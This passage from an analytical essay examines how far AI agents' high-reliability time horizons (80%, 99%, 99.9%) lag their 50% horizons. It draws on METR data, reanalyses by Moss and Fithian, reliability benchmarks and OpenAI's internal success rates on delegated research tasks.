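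Zhao then tested the assumption, used when compounding step errors, that a step is as hard in a long task as in a short one. The tasks were chains of small sums in which each answer feeds into the next. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were followed by 24 more. In a further experiment, Zhao traced most of this drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 steps to 96 lowered the success rate on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points. These are small models doing artificial sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents with tools. The effect doesn't change the delays in the tables, which are based on success across whole tasks of different lengths. But anyone who compounds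 a step error rate measured on short tasks is likely to be too optimistic about long ones.

The 99% horizon may also lag for a while and then jump, even if underlying progress is smooth, because difficulty for AI may not rise steadily with task length. Fithian found that it hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of 35 minutes on the half-life model and 9 minutes with GPT-5's slope, so both estimates are near or inside that range. If Fithian is right, an agent that falls just short of 99% on half-hour tasks will also fall just short on two-minute tasks, and its 99% horizon will be far below either estimate. Its successor may then reach 99% across the whole range at once.

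### When the pace changes

The months in the table also assume a steady doubling time, but the doubling time has been falling. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability after reasoning models appeared in 2024, though perhaps only on work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's recent progress at roughly twice its earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check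 how well supported the estimate is.

Acceleration shortens the longest waits most, because they contain the most doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months in November 2026, the 50% date for 200-hour tasks stays in July 2027. The 99% date moves from 2029 to August–November 2028, and the 99.9% date moves to early 2029. The gap between the 50% and 99.9% dates shrinks from about three years or more to 18–20 months.

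On that assumption, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, and every horizon becomes infinite by November 2029. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI which succeeds at 80% or more of everything human experts can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite 80% horizon by definition. Horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially before such a system existed. The present data are not enough to tell whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last or just as long.

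The pace could also drop, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted. If the doubling time returned to seven months after July 2027, 99% reliability on 200-hour tasks would arrive between February 2031 and April 2032, and 99.9% between January 2033 and September 2034. People who all expect 50% reliability in July 2027 could therefore forecast 99.9% anywhere from 2029 to 2034. Kwa and colleagues similarly noted that doubling the doubling time would postpone month-long tasks by a further 4.8 years, while halving o1's 50% horizon would postpone them by about 0.6 years.

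### Failures that do not depend on length

Every curve so far reaches 100% success on short enough tasks, which an error floor would prevent. Adding a floor f to the half-life model gives

success = (1 − f) × 2^(−t ÷ h)

With a failure floor of 1%, an AI succeeds at most 99% of the time, even on a one-second task. Until the floor falls below 0.5%, the AI has no 99.5% horizon to extrapolate, so forecasters can't estimate when that horizon will reach a given length. The same AI could have an infinite 80% horizon.

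| Success rate | Doublings lost, no floor | Doublings lost, 1% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 98% | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 98.9% | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 99% | 6.1 | never reached |

If agents fail at least 1% of the time even on very short tasks, this floor adds only a tenth of a doubling to the growth in time horizon needed for 80% reliability, far too little for METR to detect. Just short of 99%, it adds more than three doublings. The matching growth of the 50% and 80% horizons is therefore not evidence against a floor. If a floor exists, how fast it falls can determine when agents reach high reliability. A 1% floor that halved every year would not fall to 0.1% until early 2030, and no agent could reach 99.9% before then, however fast the 50% horizon grew.

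In METR's own data, people show something like a floor on their failure rate. Kwa and colleagues recorded 249 human attempts at single actions lasting seconds, and 13 (about 5%) failed. Hamilton's Weibull curve for people, with a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, implies that skilled professionals reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. More plausibly, people slip occasionally on any task, especially when told to work as fast as they can, and a curve without a floor can represent those slips only by becoming very flat. Agents' low values of k may partly have the same cause.

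On the same short actions, Kwa and colleagues found success rates of 97% to 100% for models from GPT-4 onwards. Several later models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 100% after rounding, which rules out a 1% floor on their failure rates for well-defined single steps. These scores are little help in judging whether there is a 0.1% floor, because a model could fail up to once in 200 attempts and still round to 100%.

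Real work offers more ways to fail at a short task. One issue in METR's own code required simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes, and the models failed it in all 30 attempts. But a contractor new to the code needed about an hour and a half, so by that measure the task was long. Some apparent floors in the failure rate on short tasks may likewise come from timing people who already know the code.

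Other failures come from the tasks themselves. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or mistakes that cannot be undone, and found that each additional kind lowered success by about eight percentage points at the same task length. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 points for both messier and cleaner tasks. This is evidence against a fixed minimum failure rate, but success rates started low, so a minimum of 1% or 2% would have been too small to see.

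## What does an 80% horizon mean, and can a 99% one be measured?

METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its 50% time horizon, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore reflects differences between tasks more than the agent's luck on any one of them.

Similarly, an 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds on 80% of attempts, counting both the tasks it always completes and its successes on uncertain ones. Its chance of completing any particular task of that length may be much higher or lower than 80%.

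### Typical tasks and random tasks

Typical-task success is an agent's success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length. Random-task success is the agent's expected success rate on a randomly chosen task of that length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separated the two and found that they give very different 80% horizons.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing an hour-long task of average difficulty, which is odds of four to one, and that half of all hour-long tasks are easier, with odds sixteen times better, and half are harder, with odds sixteen times worse. The agent succeeds on 98% of the easier tasks and 20% of the harder ones, an average of 59%. The average falls below 80% because easier tasks can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while harder ones can lower it by up to 80. To reach 80% on a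 random hour-long task, the agent would need odds of about 24 to one on a task of average difficulty. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so defining the horizon by a task of average difficulty or by a random task gives the same result.

METR fits a separate curve for each agent and treats tasks of equal length as equally hard. Moss fitted all the agents and tasks together using item response theory, a method examiners use to score tests whose questions differ in difficulty. This gave each task its own difficulty, with one part that rises with the logarithm of the time humans take and a random part that covers everything else. The random part was large enough that a sizable share of tasks were as hard for agents as typical tasks 22 times as long.

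Moss estimated that the 80% horizon is roughly ten times longer for a typical task than for a random one. The gap was wider for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 21 minutes for a typical task and 48 seconds for a random one. METR's published figure for the model was 15 minutes. The best agents in the data had a random-task 80% horizon of about six minutes. Moss thought this sounded short but was willing to believe it, because agents often need several rounds to get the details of a request right.

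### Twenty months or one year?

Moss then estimated when agents would reach tasks that take a person a month. Three growth trends fit the past data about equally well. On the exponential trend, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. On the quadratic trend, which is superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the last. The power-law trend allows doublings to speed up or slow down, but the data favoured speeding up. A fourth trend, which levels off, almost never reached a month.

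| Trend | 50% | 80%, typical task | 80%, random task | Typical to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 | 20 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 | 11 months |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 | 14 months |

These are mean dates, and the ranges around them are wide. On the exponential trend, the 95% range runs from July 2028 to October 2029 for the typical task and starts in December 2029 for the random task. Moss thinks all the ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

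According to Moss's summary, the choice of definition moves timelines by no more than about a year. That is roughly right for the two accelerating trends, but under the exponential trend the gap is 20 months. The gap is the same for tasks that would take a person 125 years, so it does not come from choosing month-long tasks. At 4.3 months per doubling, 20 months is 4.7 doublings, or a factor of about 25, which is close to the ratio between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons. A true tenfold gap would take 14 months to close. At the 3.6-month pace of November 2026, 4.7 doublings would take about 17 months.

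The random-task 80% date falls 25 months after the 50% date on the exponential trend, 14 months after it on the quadratic and 17 months after it on the power law. A forecaster who uses the typical-task definition would add only three to five months to the 50% date.

Variation in difficulty matters even more at 99%. Models of this kind usually assume that the difficulty of tasks of equal length follows a bell curve. An agent has to handle tasks 0.84 standard deviations harder than average to succeed on 80% of them, and 2.33 standard deviations harder to succeed on 99%. Scaling up the 25-month delay in that proportion gives 69 months after the 50% date, so on the exponential trend, 99% success on random month-long tasks would arrive in mid-2034. That delay is about 16 doublings, twice as many as METR's curve implies with GPT-5's slope.

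### Is METR's figure typical or random?

Moss first described METR's 80% horizon as roughly the typical-task horizon. In the comments on Moss's post, a METR staff member argued that METR's method is closer to random-task success because its fitted curve already reflects the spread of difficulty. The points near one hour, for example, include every attempt at every task of about that length, easy or hard. Moss accepted that "typical" was the wrong label but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition, because METR never averages over the spread explicitly.

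This comparison did not settle the question. For the newest agent in the data, which the staff member took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes fell between the two estimates from Moss's model, which were about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and also considered random-task success the right quantity. That model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading agents, though most were within METR's error ranges. The two reanalyses therefore move METR's estimates in opposite directions. Doubling METR's 42 minutes would give 84 minutes, which is about four doublings above Moss's 5 minutes, or more than a year at the November 2026 pace.

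The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks that no person had completed under timed conditions, whose lengths METR's researchers had estimated. Moss's model used one measure of spread for all tasks, so it treated errors in the estimated lengths as differences in difficulty. The statistician handled timed and estimated tasks separately and defined the horizon only for the timed ones.

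Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis supports METR's side of the argument. It uses the random-task definition, in which a horizon depends on the success rate on tasks drawn from a given length, and one of its models, like Moss's, averages over the spread of task difficulty. For the strongest agents, the resulting success curves nearly match a METR-style curve that has one slope for all agents. On that curve, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about five times its 80% horizon, while Moss's dates imply a ratio of more than fifty.

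Fithian also mixed measured and estimated lengths, so the estimates alone probably do not explain Moss's very short horizons. Unlike Moss, Fithian let the spread of difficulty vary with task length and allowed for similarities within task families. Fithian's models predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve did, including at the 80% level. METR's published 80% horizons are therefore a reasonable guide to success on a random task from its suite, and the 25-month delay is probably too long.

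### How many runs would show 99%?

METR publishes no 99% horizon, and a short calculation shows why. If an agent fails a fraction f of the time, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without failing is (1 − f)^n. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Fourteen such runs are enough to show 80% reliability. Showing higher reliability takes many more runs, and a single failure raises the number needed by more than half.

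| Success rate to show | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 60 | about 95 |
| 99% | about 300 | about 475 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |

An agent that only just meets the standard, with a true failure rate of one in 1,000, would pass such a test (3,000 runs without a failure) only 5% of the time. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 5,000 would pass a little over half the time.

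METR does about 1,000 runs per model. If they were all independent, all successful and all on tasks of one length, they would show a success rate of at least 99.7%. But METR spreads them over task lengths from one second to 30 hours and runs each task about six times. Fithian found that most sets of repeated runs either all pass or all fail, so the repeats add little information.

The suite's 66 shortest tasks each take a person less than a minute, and running each one six times gives 396 runs. If every run were independent, a perfect score would put an upper bound of 0.8% on the agent's failure rate. But if an agent always gets the same result on the same task, the 396 runs count as only 66. A perfect score then shows that the agent can do those 66 tasks, but the upper bound on its failure rate for other tasks of that kind is about 4.5%.

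There is even less data on longer tasks. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) counted 162 tasks in the rest of the suite, ranging from about a minute to 30 hours. That range spans 11 doublings, with about 15 tasks per doubling. In an earlier note, METR said that measuring a 99% horizon would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, which is also the number the 3/n rule gives for 99%. The tasks have to be diverse because the benchmark might otherwise leave out the kind of task the agent fails at in real use.

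### Broken tasks and uncertain lengths

More runs would not help if the tasks were faulty. An agent that did everything right can still fail a task that has a broken scoring program or ambiguous instructions. METR pointed out that if 2% of tasks were like this, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every 99% horizon as zero. A suite can measure a 99% horizon only if far fewer than 1% of its tasks are faulty. In January 2026, METR dropped 15 faulty or easily cheated tasks, nearly 9% of its original suite.

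Scoring by hand creates a similar problem. In the experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues had people score finished fixes as if reviewing a colleague's work. Maintainers' scores for the same work correlated at 88% to 91%, and contractors' scores at only 50% to 60%. Even the maintainers disagreed too often for their scores to distinguish an agent that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 97%. This will matter more as METR adds open-ended tasks, such as the ones in which its staff judged AI-designed evaluations.

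Errors in task lengths also matter more at 99%. METR estimates that a fifth of its task lengths are off by more than a factor of four. If the errors go equally in both directions, about 30 of every 300 tasks labelled as five minutes would really take more than 20. An agent that never failed a true five-minute task but failed one in ten of these mislabelled tasks would fail three of the 300, the most a 99% horizon allows. The same errors matter much less at 50%, where ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertain human times widened the error ranges of horizons by only 14%.

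Fithian counted 29% of the 228 tasks as having no valid measured human time. Removing those and the 66 shortest tasks leaves about 96, the number that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses for its estimates.

High-reliability horizons also correspond to short tasks, including those in the 2-to-30-minute range, where Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with length. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily there. For six agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, dropping that assumption changed the estimates substantially and moved some outside METR's 95% ranges.

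In Fithian's results, an agent is almost as likely to succeed on a 15-minute task as on a 4-minute one. If that holds near a 99% success rate, agents with 99% horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have nearly the same ability, although their horizons are almost two doublings apart. A forecaster who converted that gap into time at the November 2026 pace would shift the forecast by about seven months without any real difference in ability.

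One cause may be that people spend much of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that these activities often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. Two tasks can therefore have different measured lengths but contain about the same amount of work.

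### Testing METR's expectation

METR expects a similar trend at 99% because the 50% and 80% trends match, but both trends come from the same two-parameter curve, so the match is not an independent check. Moss's and Fithian's analyses don't provide one either. In both, the gap between horizons at different success rates comes from task properties that are the same for every agent, so the horizons have to move together.

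A better test is whether the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has changed as agents improved. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* listed ratios for successive OpenAI models of 3.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 5.5 for the first GPT-4, 6.8 for o1, 4.4 for o3 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Since GPT-4 the ratio has shown no steady trend, while the 50% horizon has grown more than twentyfold. This supports METR's expectation for reliability thresholds up to 80%.

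The post's author disagreed with the commenter and reported that OpenAI's curves had flattened over time (p ≈ 0.04), which would push high-reliability horizons further behind. Across all companies, however, the flattening was statistically significant only after Claude Opus 4.5, which had an unusually flat curve, was added. METR's March 2026 correction later made the curves steeper.

A drift too small to notice at 80% could still matter at 99%. On METR's curve, the 99% horizon is 3.3 times as many doublings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons rose from five to six, the 80% date would slip by about a month at the current pace, and the 99% date by about three months. The ratio varies by more than that from one model to the next.

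The extrapolation also assumes that agents become more reliable in the same way all along the curve, but GPT-5's results suggest otherwise. Near its horizon, GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks, so moving from 50% to 80% mostly means learning to do tasks it cannot do at all. Moving from 80% to 99% also requires it to stop failing occasionally at tasks it can do. These occasional failures could decline faster or slower than the consistent ones, and METR's task suite is too small to record enough of them to show which.

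### How reliable are people on the same tasks?

People fell well short of a 99% success rate in METR's tests. Kwa and colleagues report that people succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts, or 62%, at the tasks of a minute or more that METR took from its main software benchmark. On single actions lasting seconds, METR's own employees failed 5% of the time, even after METR had dropped the five questions that more than one person got wrong.

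METR also fitted its curve to the human results, which gives people a 50% horizon of about 98 minutes. The slope of that curve implies an 80% horizon of about 8 minutes and a 99% horizon of a little over one second. GPT-5's horizons are longer than people's at both 50% and 80%.

Kwa and colleagues think their estimate of the human horizon is too low. They paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task and had expected a horizon of about eight hours. But the pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others stopped for reasons unrelated to the task, perhaps boredom or an interruption. People may succeed far more often when told to check their work until they are sure of it than they did under a pay scheme that rewarded speed.

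*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these imperfect results are still a better standard than a fixed success rate, because human reliability also falls as tasks get longer and harder. On the fitted curve, people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks and would succeed on only about 7% of 167-hour tasks, which are about a month of work. Requiring an agent to succeed on 50% or 80% of month-long tasks may therefore demand much more than human-level performance.

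The proposed alternative is a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as people. It is the length at which the two fitted curves cross. Using h for the 50% horizon and β for the slope, with subscripts for agent and human:

log₂(crossing length) = (β_agent × log₂ h_agent − β_human × log₂ h_human) ÷ (β_agent − β_human)

GPT-5's success rate falls faster with task length (slope 0.81) than that of METR's contractors (slope about 0.55), and the two curves cross at about four and a half hours. GPT-5 is more reliable on tasks shorter than that, and the contractors are more reliable on longer ones.

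Human-relative horizons grew much faster than METR's, doubling every 1.9 months against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same models. If these doubling times hold, human-relative horizons reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon does so in November 2030. The author thought a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date fitted better, since an agent with the same slope as people and higher reliability on short tasks would beat them at every length. The projected date was September 2026 when agents were compared with METR's contractors, and April 2027 when they were compared with hypothetical people who succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks.

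The measure then proved unstable for Claude Opus 4.5. The agent's slope almost matched the human one, which put the formula's denominator close to zero, so a tiny error in either slope could change the result enormously. The formula gave a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. When the author assumed that people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the horizon fell to 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author warned against reading much into the larger figure and called for better human data.

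A more basic objection is that an agent's human-relative horizon can get longer when the agent gets worse at easy tasks. Failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses the human curve at a longer task length. One commenter suspected this had happened with Opus 4.5, and the author acknowledged that the model was a little less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models.

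Another commenter asked what it would mean for a person to have a 50% chance of finishing a year-long task, since most people hired for a year of work do finish it. The author answered that tasks further along METR's trend might be more like proving a difficult theorem than doing a long series of routine jobs. No one can check this yet, because METR's contractors attempted no tasks longer than about 30 hours.

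A forecaster also cannot tell from a human-relative horizon when an agent will be reliable. At the task length where GPT-5 matches METR's contractors, both succeed only about 36% of the time.

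## Is reliability improving as fast as headline scores?

METR's suite records too few occasional failures to show how fast they decline. Two research groups have tested for such failures by giving agents the same tasks several times, and OpenAI and Google have published how often agents succeed at work assigned by the companies' own staff. In most of these results, agents improve more slowly than the benchmark scores that forecasters extrapolate. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers built their measures.

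### A score made of twelve measures

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models on two benchmarks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy (the average success rate) rose a good deal, while overall reliability hardly moved. Models from all the leading developers clustered together, and Rabanser and colleagues called the result an industry-wide plateau.

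Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, and divided it into four dimensions with twelve measures in total. Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in a different order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm follows. The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. They left safety out because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

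The measure closest to a forecaster's success rate is outcome consistency. For a task that an agent passes a fraction p of the time, it is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. An agent that passes half the time scores 0, and an agent that always passes scores 1. So does an agent that always fails, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on ability.

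As a result, an agent can become more capable and score worse on outcome consistency. Suppose an agent always passes a third of its tasks, always fails another third and passes the rest half the time, much as GPT-5 did near its 50% horizon. Its success rate is 50% and its outcome consistency is 0.67. Its successor still always passes the first third, but now passes the second third half the time and the last third 90% of the time. The success rate rises to 80%, while outcome consistency falls to 0.55.

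Outcome consistency also makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The table shows a hypothetical agent with the same success rate, p, on every task and perfectly accurate confidence. Its predictability is 1 − p(1 − p), and the last column assumes nothing else about the agent changes.

| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Gain in overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.75 | |
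| 90% | 0.64 | 0.91 | 12 points out of 100 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 6 points |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.999 | less than 1 point |

Raising this agent's accuracy from 50% to 99% cuts its failure rate fiftyfold but adds only 19 points to its reliability score. Some of the lag between the two scores therefore comes from how they are calculated. The reliability plateau is still a problem for anyone who wants to leave agents unchecked, because two years of releases made them little better at repeating a result, coping with a small change or recognising a likely failure. But it is only weak evidence that failure rates are falling slowly.

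### Passing every time

A simpler measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent passes all of k attempts at the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an example from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was 25%.

If GPT-4o's chance of passing had been an independent 61% on every attempt at every task, it would have passed all eight attempts 2% of the time. Its actual rate of 25% means that it could do some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time, the same pattern that METR and Fithian found in time-horizon data. For a user who can identify the dependable tasks in advance, GPT-4o was much more useful than a model with a 61% chance on every task.

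Khanal and colleagues extended the idea to tasks of different lengths. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten open-source models attempted each task three times under each of two set-ups, one of which gave the agent a memory of earlier steps. That produced 23,392 runs. Three attempts can expose a badly inconsistent agent, but an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task would still pass all three attempts 73% of the time.

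Since few agents finish the longest tasks, Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed parts. In software engineering, the average credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The memory helped none of the ten models on long tasks and made several worse. Some models also moved several places in the rankings between medium and very long tasks.

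One of Khanal and colleagues' measures, the variance amplification factor, divides the spread of success rates among long tasks by the spread among short ones. The stronger models scored at least 2.37 and the weaker ones at most 1.26. Khanal and colleagues call a high score a sign of capability, and the arithmetic supports this, although a high score can look like instability. A model that passes 95% of short tasks and half of long ones has little spread on the short tasks and the maximum spread on the long ones, while a weak model that fails almost every long task has little spread on those.

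### Does the risk grow with length?

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks get longer and more complex. If the risk of failure per minute rose during a task, the half-life model would overestimate success rates on long tasks, and every delay calculated from it would be too short.

Their results do not require the risk of failure per minute to change. Each group of tasks is several times as long as the one before, so even a constant risk per minute makes the success rate drop by more from group to group. An agent with a half-life of two hours would pass 97% of 5-minute tasks, 89% of 20-minute tasks, 63% of 80-minute tasks and 16% of tasks lasting over five hours. The drops are 8, 26 and 47 percentage points.

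The partial-credit scores allow a rough test. Suppose an agent runs a constant risk, stops at its first error and keeps the credit it has earned. The expected credit is

share completed = (1 − e^(−u)) ÷ u

where u is the risk per minute multiplied by the length of the task. A score of 0.90 on software tasks of up to five minutes gives u = 0.215. The longest tasks are at least 24 times as long, so the model predicts a score of no more than 0.19, and the actual score was 0.44. For document processing it predicts about 0.07, and the actual score was 0.71.

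Credit therefore fell much more slowly than a constant risk of failure implies, in line with the declining hazards that Hamilton and Ord found in METR's data. The test is crude because real agents carry on after an error and may earn credit for later parts. Success on whole tasks could also fall faster than partial credit, since an agent that misses one part fails the whole task.

Document processing fits the idea of a time horizon especially badly. Agents lost about a quarter of the credit on jobs that take a person five minutes and only slightly more on jobs that take over two hours. These errors have little to do with task length, so doubling the length of task an agent can sustain would not remove them, as would be expected with an error floor.

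### When errors come in clusters

Khanal and colleagues observe that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so errors at different steps are positively correlated. With a fixed error rate per step, this correlation makes agents more likely to complete long tasks, but the researchers expect the opposite, which partly explains the expectation of rapid decline.

Take the 100-step task again, with an average error rate of 1% per step and 37% of runs free of errors when the errors are independent. Now suppose that an error is followed by another error half the time. To keep the average at 1%, errors after a correct step must become rarer, at about 0.5%, and then

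chance of an error-free run = 0.99 × (1 − 0.00505)^99 ≈ 60%

If nine in ten errors lead directly to another error, the figure is about 90%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs and the other runs have none.

The argument is stronger if confusion adds errors instead of rearranging them. Suppose the error rate after a correct step stays at 1%, but an error raises the chance of another on the next step to 50%. The agent now makes about twice as many errors, but the share of error-free runs is still 37%, because errors after the first don't affect whether a run is error-free. This kind of clustering does harm only on tasks where confusion stops the agent from repairing a first mistake it could otherwise have fixed.

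Long tasks give an agent many chances to recover from mistakes, so persistent confusion may well matter in practice. Khanal and colleagues detect "meltdowns", in which an agent starts switching between tools without a plan, by a sudden jump in disorder across its last five tool calls. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to those models' more ambitious strategies.

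The accuracy of a forecast that compounds an average step error rate therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. In the example where confusion adds errors, the average rate is about 2%, and compounding it over 100 steps predicts 13% clean runs when the actual share is 37%. Zhao's finding that steps become harder in long prompts has the opposite effect, so the forecast could be too low or too high.

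### OpenAI's own research tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested one generation of models, so their data cannot show a trend. OpenAI has tracked over time how often coding agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the original method. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

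In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human direction, so an agent that needs steering on most afternoon-long tasks can meet it.

A second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November with a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's figures for success without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

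Two length bands are just enough to fit METR's curve. With each band placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the fit gives a slope and a horizon for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
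| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew about 2.6 times in seven months, which is a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third over the same period. A forecaster who needed 80% reliability would therefore have seen little progress, despite the rapid growth at 50%.

The 80% result is much less secure than the 50% result because it depends on extrapolating a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. Rounding the four percentages to whole numbers means the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 13 to 21 minutes in October. The change between them could therefore be anything from a fall of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The 50% horizon is closer to the data, and rounding moves its doubling time only between about four and six months.

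The kind of task matters more than its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, and on 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run and serve models. The odds of success were eleven times as high for the first kind of job. On a typical METR slope, making a task about sixteen times as long lowers the odds by the same factor.

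OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the rise between March and October may not come entirely from better agents. If agents succeeded at about 80% of monitoring jobs and 25% of all others, raising the share of monitoring jobs from 20% to 40% would lift overall success from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. That 11-point gain is almost half the rise OpenAI recorded on tasks of two to four hours.

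Changes in the mix may have pushed the success rate both up and down. OpenAI's September report describes notable growth in monitoring, which would raise the rate, and growing delegation of higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower it. Researchers also had less attention to spare for each agent, as OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. A researcher running several agents may step in less often, so some runs that would have counted as assisted would instead count as unassisted successes or failures.

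### A thirty-three-fold gap

Naam based the case against benchmark forecasts on these internal data and on figures from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google compare the same models on both sides, at 80% success. The benchmark horizons are METR equivalents converted from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR did not measure them directly.

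Naam also makes a comparison with the best models available on 1 September, whose converted 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 12 minutes for OpenAI is close to the 13 to 16 minutes from the curve above, which suggests that the two calculations use much the same data.

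Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam also answers three objections: that the index may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data are public, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Naam had little evidence from Anthropic for answering the second objection because the company has not released comparable data.

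Impossible tasks deserve the most attention because even a modest number can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. A task may be impossible because a researcher asks for a result that the data cannot support, or abandons the job halfway. If 19% of delegated tasks of every length are impossible, an agent must succeed at 99% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a typical METR slope, the measured 80% horizon is then about 31 times shorter than it would be without the impossible tasks, which is nearly all of Naam's 33-fold gap. If 20% or more of the tasks are impossible, there is no 80% horizon.

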